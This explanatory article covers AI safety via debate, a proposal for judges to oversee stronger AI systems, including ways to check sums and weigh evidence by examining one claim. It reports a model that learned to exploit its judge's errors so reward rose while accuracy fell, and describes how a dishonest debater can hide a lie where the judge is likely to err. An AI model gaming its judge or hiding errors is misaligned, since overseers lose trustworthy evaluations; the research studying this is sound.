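# How an AI debate can weigh many lines of evidence while examining only one

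## The debate game and the problem of many lines of evidence

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, normally a human, and the winner is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Later work includes a good deal of theory, mostly by researchers who study how hard problems are to solve and to check, and a smaller number of experiments with people and language models. One difficulty was already clear in the 2018 paper. A debate follows a single line of argument to its end, but the answers to many questions depend on the combined weight of many separate considerations.

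### Why human feedback runs out

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rate highly. Irving and colleagues asked how far this can go. On an easy task, such as classifying an image, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. On a harder task, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person can't do it but can recognise success. On still harder tasks, the person can't tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw in the bad one is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may not be able to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, and the objection may have a flaw of its own. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other's objections until they reach something the person can decide.

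In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate experiments with human debaters in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same problem in a model at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates the answers.) They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge and without using the correct answers. The trained model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they added a second player who criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without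 the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The researchers put less weight on this small gain at the peak than on accuracy holding up as training went on. They also had to cap the length of the criticisms, because the critic otherwise learned to win by writing more.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of their game has five steps:

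1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns Alice or Bob a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The same model can play both parts, which keeps them evenly matched. Once training is over, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

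The reward is zero-sum because correctness depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. They saw that nobody has a definition of honesty to reward, so the two could agree on statements that sound consistent but are both lies.

The proposal depends on what the 2018 paper calls the central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both players should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training might find that strategy. The paper says outright that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

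The evidence so far is mixed. In the original test, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters picked the six pixels. However, the dishonest player could only choose which true pixels to show, so the test was very different from a debate in which a player can lie in words.

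Barnes and colleagues found that debates between people were much messier. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand and drew the judge's attention away from the weak parts of their argument, and the honest side often failed to get them to commit to a clear position.

More recently, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people without expertise judged debates between two copies of a strong language model about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but the study deliberately gave about half the judges a false belief about the topic at the start, so the rise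 is more informative than the final accuracy. When weaker AI models judged, debate helped some and hurt others.

### One path through the tree

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

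The debate continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't stop just because the judge feels certain. After Bob's first move, the judge may have been quite sure about Bali, having forgotten about the passport.

Nobody in this debate lists the considerations. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, it is February, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States, but none of this comes up. If Alice had said "Hawaii" on her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and by switching she admitted it. (It is a teaching example. A strong Alice would not raise the passport if she could foresee Bob's answer.)

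All the statements either debater could make, with all the possible replies, form a tree. The full reason an answer is right is the entire tree, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained that one path can stand for the whole argument because a strong opponent chooses where the debate goes. If Alice's answer depends on three sub-answers and one of them is false, a strong opponent picks that one and the debate continues there. So if a strong opponent who is free to challenge any sub-answer never reaches a false one, none of them was false. The board game Go works in a similar way. A novice cannot assess an expert's opening move, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out, and the result is evidence about the opening.

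There is a mathematical version of this. Replace the judge with a simple program H that takes in a question and some statements and returns yes or no. In a debate of two moves, Alice makes a statement x and Bob a reply y, and Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

that is, if some statement of hers survives every reply to the question q. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of moves may grow in step with a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and as much time as it likes. A judge of the same ability who only checks finished answers is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. It assumes perfect play by debaters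 with unlimited computing power, and a judge who makes no mistakes.

The assumption about the debaters matters a great deal. In the same interview, Irving imagined a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. Bob can refute the claim by pointing to the swan, but if he is too weak to find it, he loses and the judge is left with a false belief.

### Where a single path is not enough

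The passport could decide the holiday question because it overrides the other considerations. If the passport won't come, the beaches don't matter. Most considerations, such as price, weather and travelling time, only count a little for or against a destination, and the sensible answer comes from weighing them together.

One of Irving and colleagues' worries about debate was that many judgments require combining different lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. They suggested having one player summarize the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary, so that the debate ends up on a single consideration. They wrote that this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations (if a stated total is wrong, something that went into it must be wrong), but that "it is not clear if it yields the right outcome in general". They also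 worried that debaters may be able to combine evidence correctly only if the judge understands how probabilistic reasoning works, and that it could be impossible to persuade a judge to trust unfamiliar methods.

Even plain averages are awkward to debate. Irving's example in the 2019 interview was people's average height. Without random sampling, Alice has to defend her figure by splitting the world's population in two, then splitting whichever half Bob disputes, and so on down to one individual. For eight billion people, that takes about 33 rounds. He found it even harder to see how to handle a debater who has looked at all the past weather data and just has a feeling that it will rain tomorrow. That feeling may be well founded, but it isn't a list of items Bob could challenge.

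### Does the literature support the drug?

To illustrate the parts of the remedy, suppose that researchers have published nine trials of a drug, and the question is whether this literature supports using it. This example is adapted from one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), in which a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers are correct and support it.

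Each trial is a *line of evidence*, a consideration that someone can examine on its own. Alice's *summary* lists all nine trials and gives each a value, pass if it is sound and favourable and fail if it isn't. She says six pass and concludes that the literature supports the drug. The *combining rule*, here a majority vote, turns the nine values into one conclusion.

Bob disputes the fourth trial, and the debate does not return to the other eight. Alice says that the fourth trial was sound because its analysis covered every patient who enrolled. Bob says that the analysis left out the patients who dropped out. Alice denies it, and Bob points to the table of results. This repeated narrowing to one part of what the other side has said is called *zooming in*. The claim that remains at the end is the *final claim*. Here, it is that the table covers all 260 patients who enrolled. The judge could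 not have reviewed all nine trials, but can look at the table and see that it covers only 212 patients.

Bob wins at that point, although five sound and favourable trials out of nine would still be a majority. Under the 2018 rules, one exposed flaw is enough to lose, whatever else the debater argued, because otherwise the debate would have to examine every branch. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural and to need explicit instruction. The rule is useful because, if the literature does not support the drug, at most four trials really pass. At least two of Alice's six must then fail, and Bob has to find only one.

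*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a similar debate over a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw, Bob objects, and human raters consider only whether the study has that flaw.

The same paper gives the standard definitions of when such a procedure works. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does. Here c must be above one half and s below it, and ideally c is 1 and s is 0. So an honest Alice should be able to win if the literature supports the drug, and an honest Bob should be able to stop her if it doesn't.

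The summary procedure has both properties only if everyone accepts the combining rule, the challenger can find the false part, and the judge can settle the final claim.

The debate itself does not produce the rule for combining the trials. Even if Alice's nine values are correct, the literature supports the drug under a majority vote but not under a rule that every trial must pass. Adding up the measured effects could support either conclusion, depending on how large the three failing trials were. Examining one trial cannot settle which of these rules to use. Li and colleagues therefore have all parties agree on a simple rule at the start. The rule includes a check that the proposed breakdown settles the question, and this check must be easy for a human to verify. A debater whose breakdown fails the check loses immediately. For the drug, the check would have to cover whether Alice's nine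 trials are all the trials there are.

Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result depends on Bob being able to find the false entry, and that finding a flaw may take far more computation than building the argument that contains it. Barnes and colleagues had already encountered arguments too big for either debater to understand, in which the honest debater knew there was a mistake but could not say where. Researchers now call these obfuscated arguments.

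Experiments also suggest that the challenger's skill matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, the three in which the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings is a small sample, and the researchers present the pattern as a hypothesis.

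The hope is that debaters can reduce almost any dispute to something a human judge can look up. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine an argument over a large software change that comes down to which version of a library is running, which takes a moment to check. But OpenAI, in its announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), cautioned that people might judge badly even after the debaters have reached the simplest disputed facts. Judges can also fail to check the answers at all closely. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit, the judges checked the proposed answers far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise.

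A final claim about the number of patients in a table is among the easiest to check. Bob could equally have argued that the fourth trial measured recovery in the wrong way. That claim is just as narrow, but reading the table would not settle it.

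## How a stated total can be checked by examining one term

Irving and colleagues used addition as their example of a combining rule for which the summary procedure works perfectly. In the holiday case, suppose that eight considerations bear on whether to choose Alaska. Each has a score, positive if it counts for Alaska and negative if it counts against. The rule is to add the scores and choose Alaska if the total is above zero. (Whether scores like these can simply be added depends on how the lines of evidence relate to one another, but this example assumes they can.) The judge can look up any one score and can add two numbers, but has no time to go through the whole list. A judge could in fact read eight scores, but the procedure is the same for eight million.

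The debate runs like this:

1. Alice states the total.
2. She cuts the list in half and states a total for each half.
3. The judge adds the two partial totals. If they don't make the number Alice is defending, she loses.
4. Bob names a half whose total he says is false.
5. Alice now defends the total of that half in the same way, cutting it in two again, until the disputed part is a single score.
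6. The judge looks up that score. If it matches Alice's figure, she wins. Otherwise Bob does.

Suppose the true scores are 4, −2, 3, 1, −5, 2, −1 and 1. They add up to 3, so the judge should go. Alice claims the total is −1.

| Round | Scores in dispute | Total Alice defends | Her two partial totals | True partial totals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st to 8th | −1 | 2 and −3 | 6 and −3 | 1st to 4th |
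| 2 | 1st to 4th | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 3rd and 4th |
| 3 | 3rd and 4th | 0 | −1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3rd |

Alice's arithmetic is correct in every round, but by the end she claims that the third score is −1. The judge looks it up and finds that it is 3. The judge has done three small additions and looked at one of the eight scores.

Alice did not have to settle on the third score in advance. In round 2 she could have said −2 and 4, which would have moved the missing four points into the first pair. This wouldn't have saved her, because Bob chooses a half after hearing both figures. If he had to choose before Alice gave her numbers, she could state that half correctly and put the whole lie in the other one.

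### Why there is always a false part

For any group of scores, let the error be Alice's stated total minus the true total. The true total of a group is the sum of the true totals of its two halves. Once the judge has confirmed that Alice's figures add up as well, subtracting one equation from the other gives

error of the group = error of the left half + error of the right half.

If a group's stated total is false but equals the sum of the totals stated for its two halves, at least one of those two totals must also be false. The same reasoning applies to the half with the false total, and so on at each level. If Bob always picks a half with a false total, he reaches a single false score after k rounds on a list of 2ᵏ scores.

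In the example, the error stayed at −4 at every step because Alice put all of it in one half each time. She could instead have spread it over all eight scores, making each one wrong by half a point. A judge who can't measure scores that finely might not notice.

If the total is true and Alice states the true partial totals, every half Bob can choose is also true, so the debate ends on a true score. So with perfect play, an honest Alice always wins when the total is true and an honest Bob always wins when it is false, which makes both completeness and soundness perfect.

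Alice can still lose when her total is true. Suppose she correctly says 3 but gives the halves as 7 and −4, which add up to 3 but are both false. The guarantee holds only if she is right at every level, so she needs to know the partial totals as well as the answer.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues applied this procedure to a much larger sum, the number of primes below 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly check whether any one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check, or about 10³⁰ when n = 100. The fastest method the paper cites takes roughly the square root of that, or 10¹⁵ steps.

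In the debate, Alice states the number of primes below x and the number below x/2. The judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If Alice's count for the whole range is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way and continue until they disagree about a single number. For n = 100, this takes 100 rounds. The judge only adds and subtracts, then tests whether the final number is prime.

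Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She says that 11 lie below 32, which is true, and that 8 lie between 32 and 63, where there are really 7. Bob disputes the upper range, so Alice splits it in half, and her count for one of the halves must again be too high. Suppose the error falls in the range 48 to 63, then 48 to 55, then 48 to 51, then 50 to 51. After six rounds she is claiming that 51 is prime, which is false because 51 = 3 × 17.

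The two halves must cover the range without overlapping. There are six primes up to 14. If Alice may split the range into "0 to 7" and "7 to 14", she can correctly count four primes in the first half (2, 3, 5 and 7) and three in the second (7, 11 and 13), for a false total of seven. The 2018 paper avoids this by including the lower end of each range and excluding the upper end.

### One long list or many short rounds

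Alice could also write out all the scores at once, with the running total after each. If the final total is false, at least one line must contain a misquoted score or an error in adding the score to the previous total. Bob points to one such line, and the judge needs to read only that line and the one before it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read in a debate of this kind. In its version, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the position of one faulty step. The judge reads that position, which takes about log₂ m bits for m steps, and then three more bits for the step's claimed result and its two inputs. For an input of a million bits, the paper puts the total at around 20 bits.

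The judge must read at least log₂ n bits if every one of the n inputs might matter. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, can reach at most about 2^ℓ places. If ℓ were less than log₂ n, some input could change the answer without the judge ever being able to see it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge who looks at random places, and may err up to a third of the time, can lower this minimum by only about three bits.

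All the work falls on Alice, who has to write the whole list, which for the primes would be about 10³⁰ lines. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large software change, where the AI that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Between the two extremes, Alice can split the list into more than two parts per round. People have studied this trade-off between parts and rounds for blockchains, public ledgers where publishing data is expensive. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a very similar game, in which a solver and a challenger disagree about a computation of t steps. In each round, the solver lists c intermediate states and the challenger gives the number of the first one that differs from her own. After log t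 / log c rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to one step. In *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling such disputes on Bitcoin, the parties fix the number of rounds beforehand. With n parts per round and l rounds, they can handle up to nˡ steps.

For a list of a million scores, the choice looks like this:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Partial totals Alice states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 |
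| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Splitting the sum into ten parts per round seems a good choice for a human judge, who reads 50% more than with halving but sits through six rounds instead of twenty.

Irving and colleagues remark that if statements have to be short enough for a person to read, a debate on any question that rests on statistics needs some depth. Even when the question is only about an average, the number of rounds has to grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Finding the best of a thousand holiday destinations takes only two moves if the judge can compare any two. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Checking a claim about their average price takes ten rounds of halving, because no single price can refute it.

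According to Irving and colleagues, the debaters must also compute the statistic for each subset and specify subsets in a way the human judge understands. "Everyone in Norway" meets the second requirement, but "everyone on page 40,000 of Alice's list" may not, because the judge can't know who should be on that page. The dispute could then shift from people's heights to who belongs on which page.

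In principle, a long debate isn't necessarily hard to follow, because in each round of halving the judge needs only the total under dispute and the two new partial totals. Irving and colleagues point out that the theory still works when the judge sees only a few statements at a time, provided each is reasonably short, but they suspect that people would find this unnatural and make more mistakes.

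### What partial totals keep and group verdicts lose

The proof above relies on the fact that a group of scores affects the grand total only through the group's own total. You could replace the first four scores in the holiday example (4, −2, 3 and 1) with any other four that add up to 6, and the final answer would be the same. Most other ways of summarizing a group leave out details that could change the final answer.

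Suppose Alice reports a majority vote among nine trials of a drug by dividing them into three groups of three. In each of the first two groups, two trials favour the drug and one doesn't. In the third, all three go against it. Alice says that the first two groups favour the drug and the third doesn't, so the drug wins by two groups to one. But four trials favour the drug and five go against it.

Everything Alice said about the groups is true, so she will win whichever one Bob disputes. The false step is from the groups to the conclusion. It counts each group as one vote, whether the group split 2–1 or 0–3, and so ignores the margins, which determine the overall result. Adding more levels makes this worse. With 81 trials grouped in threes through four levels, 16 favourable trials can be enough for a favourable final verdict.

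Li and colleagues define a combining rule as acceptable only if correct answers to the parts always produce the correct answer to the whole. Taking the majority of all nine trials meets this condition, but taking the majority of group majorities does not.

Alice can fix this by reporting the counts in favour, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4 out of 9. The majority vote is then a sum followed by a comparison, and the judge can check the sum by halving, like any other. The same method works for averages. If 100 men average 178 cm and 300 women average 165 cm, the whole group averages 168.25 cm, which can't be worked out from the two averages alone. But if Alice states the total height and the number of people for each group, both can be added across the groups.

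A claim about the median, the middle value of a list, can also be checked this way, even though the median of a list can't always be computed from the medians of its groups. For example, if the numbers 1 to 9 are split into the groups (1, 2, 9), (3, 4, 8) and (5, 6, 7), the group medians are 2, 4 and 6. The median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. Alice can defend "the median is 5" by claiming that four numbers are smaller than 5 and four are larger, because these are counts, which can be added up across groups. In all of these cases, the task is to find what must be recorded for each group so that nothing relevant is lost.

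### Any rule with explicit steps

Splitting the dispute in half also works when the claim isn't about a sum. Suppose a calculation starts with 8 and has four steps: halve it, add 6, halve it, add 1. The values are 8, 4, 10, 5 and 6, but Alice claims that the result is 8. Bob asks for the value after two steps, and she correctly says 10. He then disputes her claim that the last two steps turn 10 into 8, so she has to state the value between them. If she says 5, she is claiming that 5 + 1 = 8. If she says 7, she is claiming that half of 10 is 7. The judge can see that either claim is false.

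The general argument is much the same as for sums. Both sides know the starting point, and each step has only one possible outcome. Suppose Alice's final result is false. If the midpoint she states is true, the remaining steps can't lead from it to her result, so the second half of her account is false. If the midpoint is false, so is the first half. Bob therefore always has a false half to pick, until one step remains. Irving and colleagues point out that, for arguments in general, a long chain of reasoning becomes a shallow tree if the debater states the conclusion of the first half and the debate then goes into one half or the other.

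The same method works for many ways of combining evidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a study half weight if an earlier study on the list used the same patients. Separate subtotals for the two halves of the list won't work, because a study's contribution depends on the studies before it. But the reviewer can keep a record of the total so far and the groups of patients already seen, and update it by a fixed rule after each study. Alice states the record at the halfway point, and the debate continues as before. The record must contain everything that later steps need and be short enough for the judge to read.

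This method works for every problem in PSPACE. That is the 2018 theorem about debate with a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in a line or two from a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of moves and replies. The halving argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch in a footnote, shows more directly why the theorem is true.

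A computer with s bits of memory can be in at most 2ˢ different states, and if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. A computation that finishes must therefore do so within 2ˢ steps, so s rounds of halving are enough to narrow it to a single step. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than any machine could carry out. The debate takes 1,000 rounds, Alice states 1,000 bits in each round, and the judge checks only one step.

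Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE under these rules, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, keeping only the current one in memory. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers whose steps alternate between "some choice works" and "every choice works".

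Checking a single step is harder when the steps of a simulation involve random noise, because Alice can choose the noise. For example, if the question is what typically happens in 100 coin flips, she could report 100 heads. Each flip could have come up heads, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Here he could point out that the number of heads is far too high, but Irving and colleagues doubted that an honest debater could always find such a sign. In theory, fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question makes every step definite again, but they thought it unlikely that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game. They left the problem open.

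### What the theorem takes for granted

The debaters' unlimited computing power is a large assumption. Alice has to produce the correct midpoint of a calculation with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps whenever Bob asks for it, and Bob has to know whether it is correct. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

Much smaller sums can cause the same trouble. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. An AI system may rely on a rule of thumb simply because it worked well throughout training. To defend it by halving, the system would say how well the rule did on the first half of the training data and how well on the second, and invite a challenge to either. But a system that learns efficiently throws these partial results away. It has kept the lesson and lost the subtotals, so an honest Alice can't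 answer and Bob can't tell which half to dispute. (A Bob who knows that the total is false but can't find the false half needs a different kind of debate altogether.)

The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the final claim exactly right. This holds in the mathematics because the judge's own program defines the right answer. A human judge who misreads one score in a thousand may seem nearly as good, but would misread about a thousand scores in a list of a million. If Alice can guess which ones, she can put her whole lie on one of them and steer the debate there, so the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether she can find the errors.

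Finally, there has to be a formal rule, with steps definite enough that the judge can say whether any one of them follows. This assumption bears most directly on the worry about combining evidence. Irving and colleagues thought that a sufficiently sophisticated judge might overcome the difficulty under simple conditions, but that the result might fail where AI systems have to reason informally, or where people can't formalise their own criteria for judging. Their doubt about the general case therefore doesn't extend to majority votes, medians or rules with exceptions, which all work, given strong enough debaters, as long as someone can write the rule down.

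An experienced reviewer who reads nine trials and concludes that the drug probably works has not followed such a rule, or at least not one she could state. If asked for the midpoint, she might say that the evidence looked promising after four trials. That may be true, but it leaves out the margin, as the verdict of a group of three does, and probably other things that affected how she read the fifth trial. Bob can't show that either half of her account is false, and the judge can't check that her conclusion follows from them.

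## When separate lines of evidence can be added together

A reviewer who can't say how she weighed nine trials could use a rule from probability theory that gives each line of evidence a number and adds the numbers. A debate can then check the total by repeatedly halving the list. But adding the numbers is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent in a particular sense. Otherwise, Alice's conclusion can be badly wrong even if every entry in her summary is accurate.

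### From probabilities to a sum

The rule uses the odds of a hypothesis, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 3/4 means odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of 1/11 means odds of 1 to 10.

Let H be the hypothesis and E a finding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

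where the bar means "given". The same formula holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the formula for H by the formula for not H cancels P(E) and leaves

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The ratio at the end is the Bayes factor. If a trial would come out favourably 60% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, a favourable result triples the odds that the drug works. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the *weight of evidence*, and

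log of new odds = log of old odds + weight of evidence.

In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good recounts how Alan Turing used the Bayes factor in 1941 for wartime codebreaking, on which Good also worked. Turing measured evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, about 3 double them, and about 4.8 triple them. Good put one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, near the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. According to *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce came very close to the same definition of weight of evidence in 1878.

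Good's simplest example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other number is four-fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about 1. If 8 of 20 throws are sixes, the total is a little over 12 decibans, which multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by nearly 18. Alice can defend this total in the same way as any other sum.

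Alice's total can be correct and still favour the wrong answer, so a judge who confirms it has learned only which answer the evidence supports. Turing showed that when the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. If the evidence is expected to favour the truth by 9 decibans, the standard deviation is also about 9, and the total will favour the wrong answer roughly 15% of the time.

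### Five reports, or one report five times

Suppose the odds of a minister resigning this week are 1 to 10, or about 9%. Then five newspapers report that she will resign. Each report, read alone, triples the odds. If the five reports are independent, the odds triple five times, to 243 to 10, a probability of 96%. If all five repeat one source, the odds triple only once, and the probability is 23%.

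| Separate sources behind the five reports | Odds of resignation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| 2 | 9 to 10 | 47% |
| 3 | 27 to 10 | 73% |
| 4 | 81 to 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 243 to 10 | 96% |

Reading the reports one by one wouldn't show which row applies, because each report triples the odds for someone who has seen none of the others. Alice's five entries are therefore accurate in every row. If she adds them up and claims 96%, Bob can examine any report and the judge will find that report's value correct.

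The mistake to avoid when adding lines of evidence is double counting. Good points out that the same evidence has a Bayes factor of one when used a second time, and so a weight of zero. His example is a juror who treats the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt, although the reasons for the trial overlap with the evidence the juror is about to hear.

The starting odds are therefore also an entry in the summary, and Bob may dispute them like any other entry. They are often hard to settle. Good notes that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller for a random person in the world than for someone known to live in the village where the crime took place. If the odds of the minister resigning had started at 1 to 1,000, five independent reports would have raised the probability to only about 20%.

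### What "independent" has to mean

For two findings, the derivation gives a formula that Good writes as

W(H : E₁ & E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁),

where W is the weight and the colon stands for "provided by". The last term is the weight of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. Alice can work out the two entries separately and add them only if this term equals the weight of E₂ on its own.

*Conditional independence* guarantees that separate lines of evidence can be added together. It means that if hypothesis H is true, learning finding E₁ tells you nothing more about finding E₂, and the same holds if H is false. Conditionally independent findings can still be related. Two honest witnesses to an accident will tend to agree about the colour of the car because they both saw it. Their agreement is a problem only when seeing the same car doesn't fully explain it, for instance because they talked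 before giving their statements.

The weights of two lines of evidence can sometimes be added even if one line affects the other. A favourable first trial may attract money and so double the chance that somebody runs a second trial and gets a favourable result. If the chance doubles whether or not the drug works, the doubling cancels out of the Bayes factor, so the weights still add.

Good adds that findings are usually independent in this sense only when H and its rival are both simple statistical hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every outcome. Suppose the die may be loaded as before, but nobody knows towards which face. One throw is now no evidence either way, because each face is exactly as probable as with a fair die. Two threes in a row are 1.2 times as probable if the die is loaded, and a hundred in a row would settle the matter, although each throw has zero weight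 by itself. "The drug works" isn't a simple hypothesis either, since it doesn't specify how well. Even if you already know that the drug works, a large benefit in one trial makes you expect a large benefit in the next, so the results aren't independent.

Independence also depends on how one measures support. In the table of newspaper reports, every new source adds the same 4.8 decibans. But the same five sources raise the probability by about 14, 24, 26, 16 and 7 percentage points, so no source has a fixed change in probability that Alice could enter in her list. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson (2001) showed that many probabilistic measures of support satisfy some of Peirce's basic requirements for independent evidence. He argued that further natural requirements rule out all but a very small class of these measures.

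In ordinary speech, people often call lines of evidence independent when they come from different methods or materials. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence and distinguish it from probabilistic independence. They argue that ontic independence isn't enough, and show that lines with different origins can support a hypothesis less strongly together than each does alone.

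Adding the weights of two pieces of evidence can give the wrong answer even when the two are unrelated. Suppose Carla and David each had a 10% chance of being away yesterday, and neither's plans affected the other's. The hypothesis that exactly one of them was away has a probability of 18%. Carla's train ticket proves that she was away, which by itself raises the probability to 90%. David's hotel bill proves that he was away, and by itself it also raises the probability to 90%. Adding the weights of the ticket and the bill gives 99.7%, but together they prove that both were away, so the hypothesis is false.

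The same issue affects the common advice to prefer varied evidence over more of the same. Claveau and Grenier describe a Bayesian model of scientific inference, built by Bovens and Hartmann, in which more varied evidence does not always give more support. So Alice can't establish that her lines of evidence are independent just by pointing out that they come from different laboratories.

### The chain rule and its price

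Alice can always correct the sum by weighing each line of evidence given the lines before it. If the five newspapers share one source, she enters 4.8 decibans for the first report and 0 for each of the others. This is Good's formula applied repeatedly, an instance of the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require the lines to be independent. The summary doesn't get longer, the entries add up to the right total, and halving still works.

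The difficulty comes when the debate has narrowed to one line of evidence. With thirty lines, the final claim may be that the thirtieth adds 2 decibans for someone who already knows the other twenty-nine. To check this, the judge has to ask how probable the thirtieth finding would be, given all the others, if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The judge is then back to considering nearly all the evidence at once.

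The claim is sometimes still easy to judge. For example, "The fourth report adds nothing, because it copies the first" requires the judge to consider only one other line. If thirty lines fall into ten groups of three, and only lines in the same group depend on one another, the judge never needs to keep more than two other lines in mind. The repair takes a lot of work when every line depends a little on all the others.

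Describing all the possible dependencies in advance takes even more work. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* (2016) examines this problem in networks of arguments that attack one another. Without an independence assumption, users have to supply probabilities for every possible selection from the network, and the number of selections grows exponentially, passing a million with twenty arguments. The paper concludes that models without the assumption might not be applicable in many situations, but also acknowledges that the assumption isn't always appropriate.

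Under the chain rule, a line's value also depends on its position in the list. If Alice puts the fourth newspaper first, that report gets 4.8 decibans and the original first report gets 0, but the total stays the same. According to Good, people judging evidence might benefit from imagining it in a different order, and from splitting it into pieces to check their judgments for consistency. Bob could run a similar check by asking Alice to restate her weights with the list reversed. If the two totals differ, at least one of her entries is false, and the judge can see this without knowing anything about the evidence. But an honest Alice then needs to know the right weights for any order Bob might ask for.

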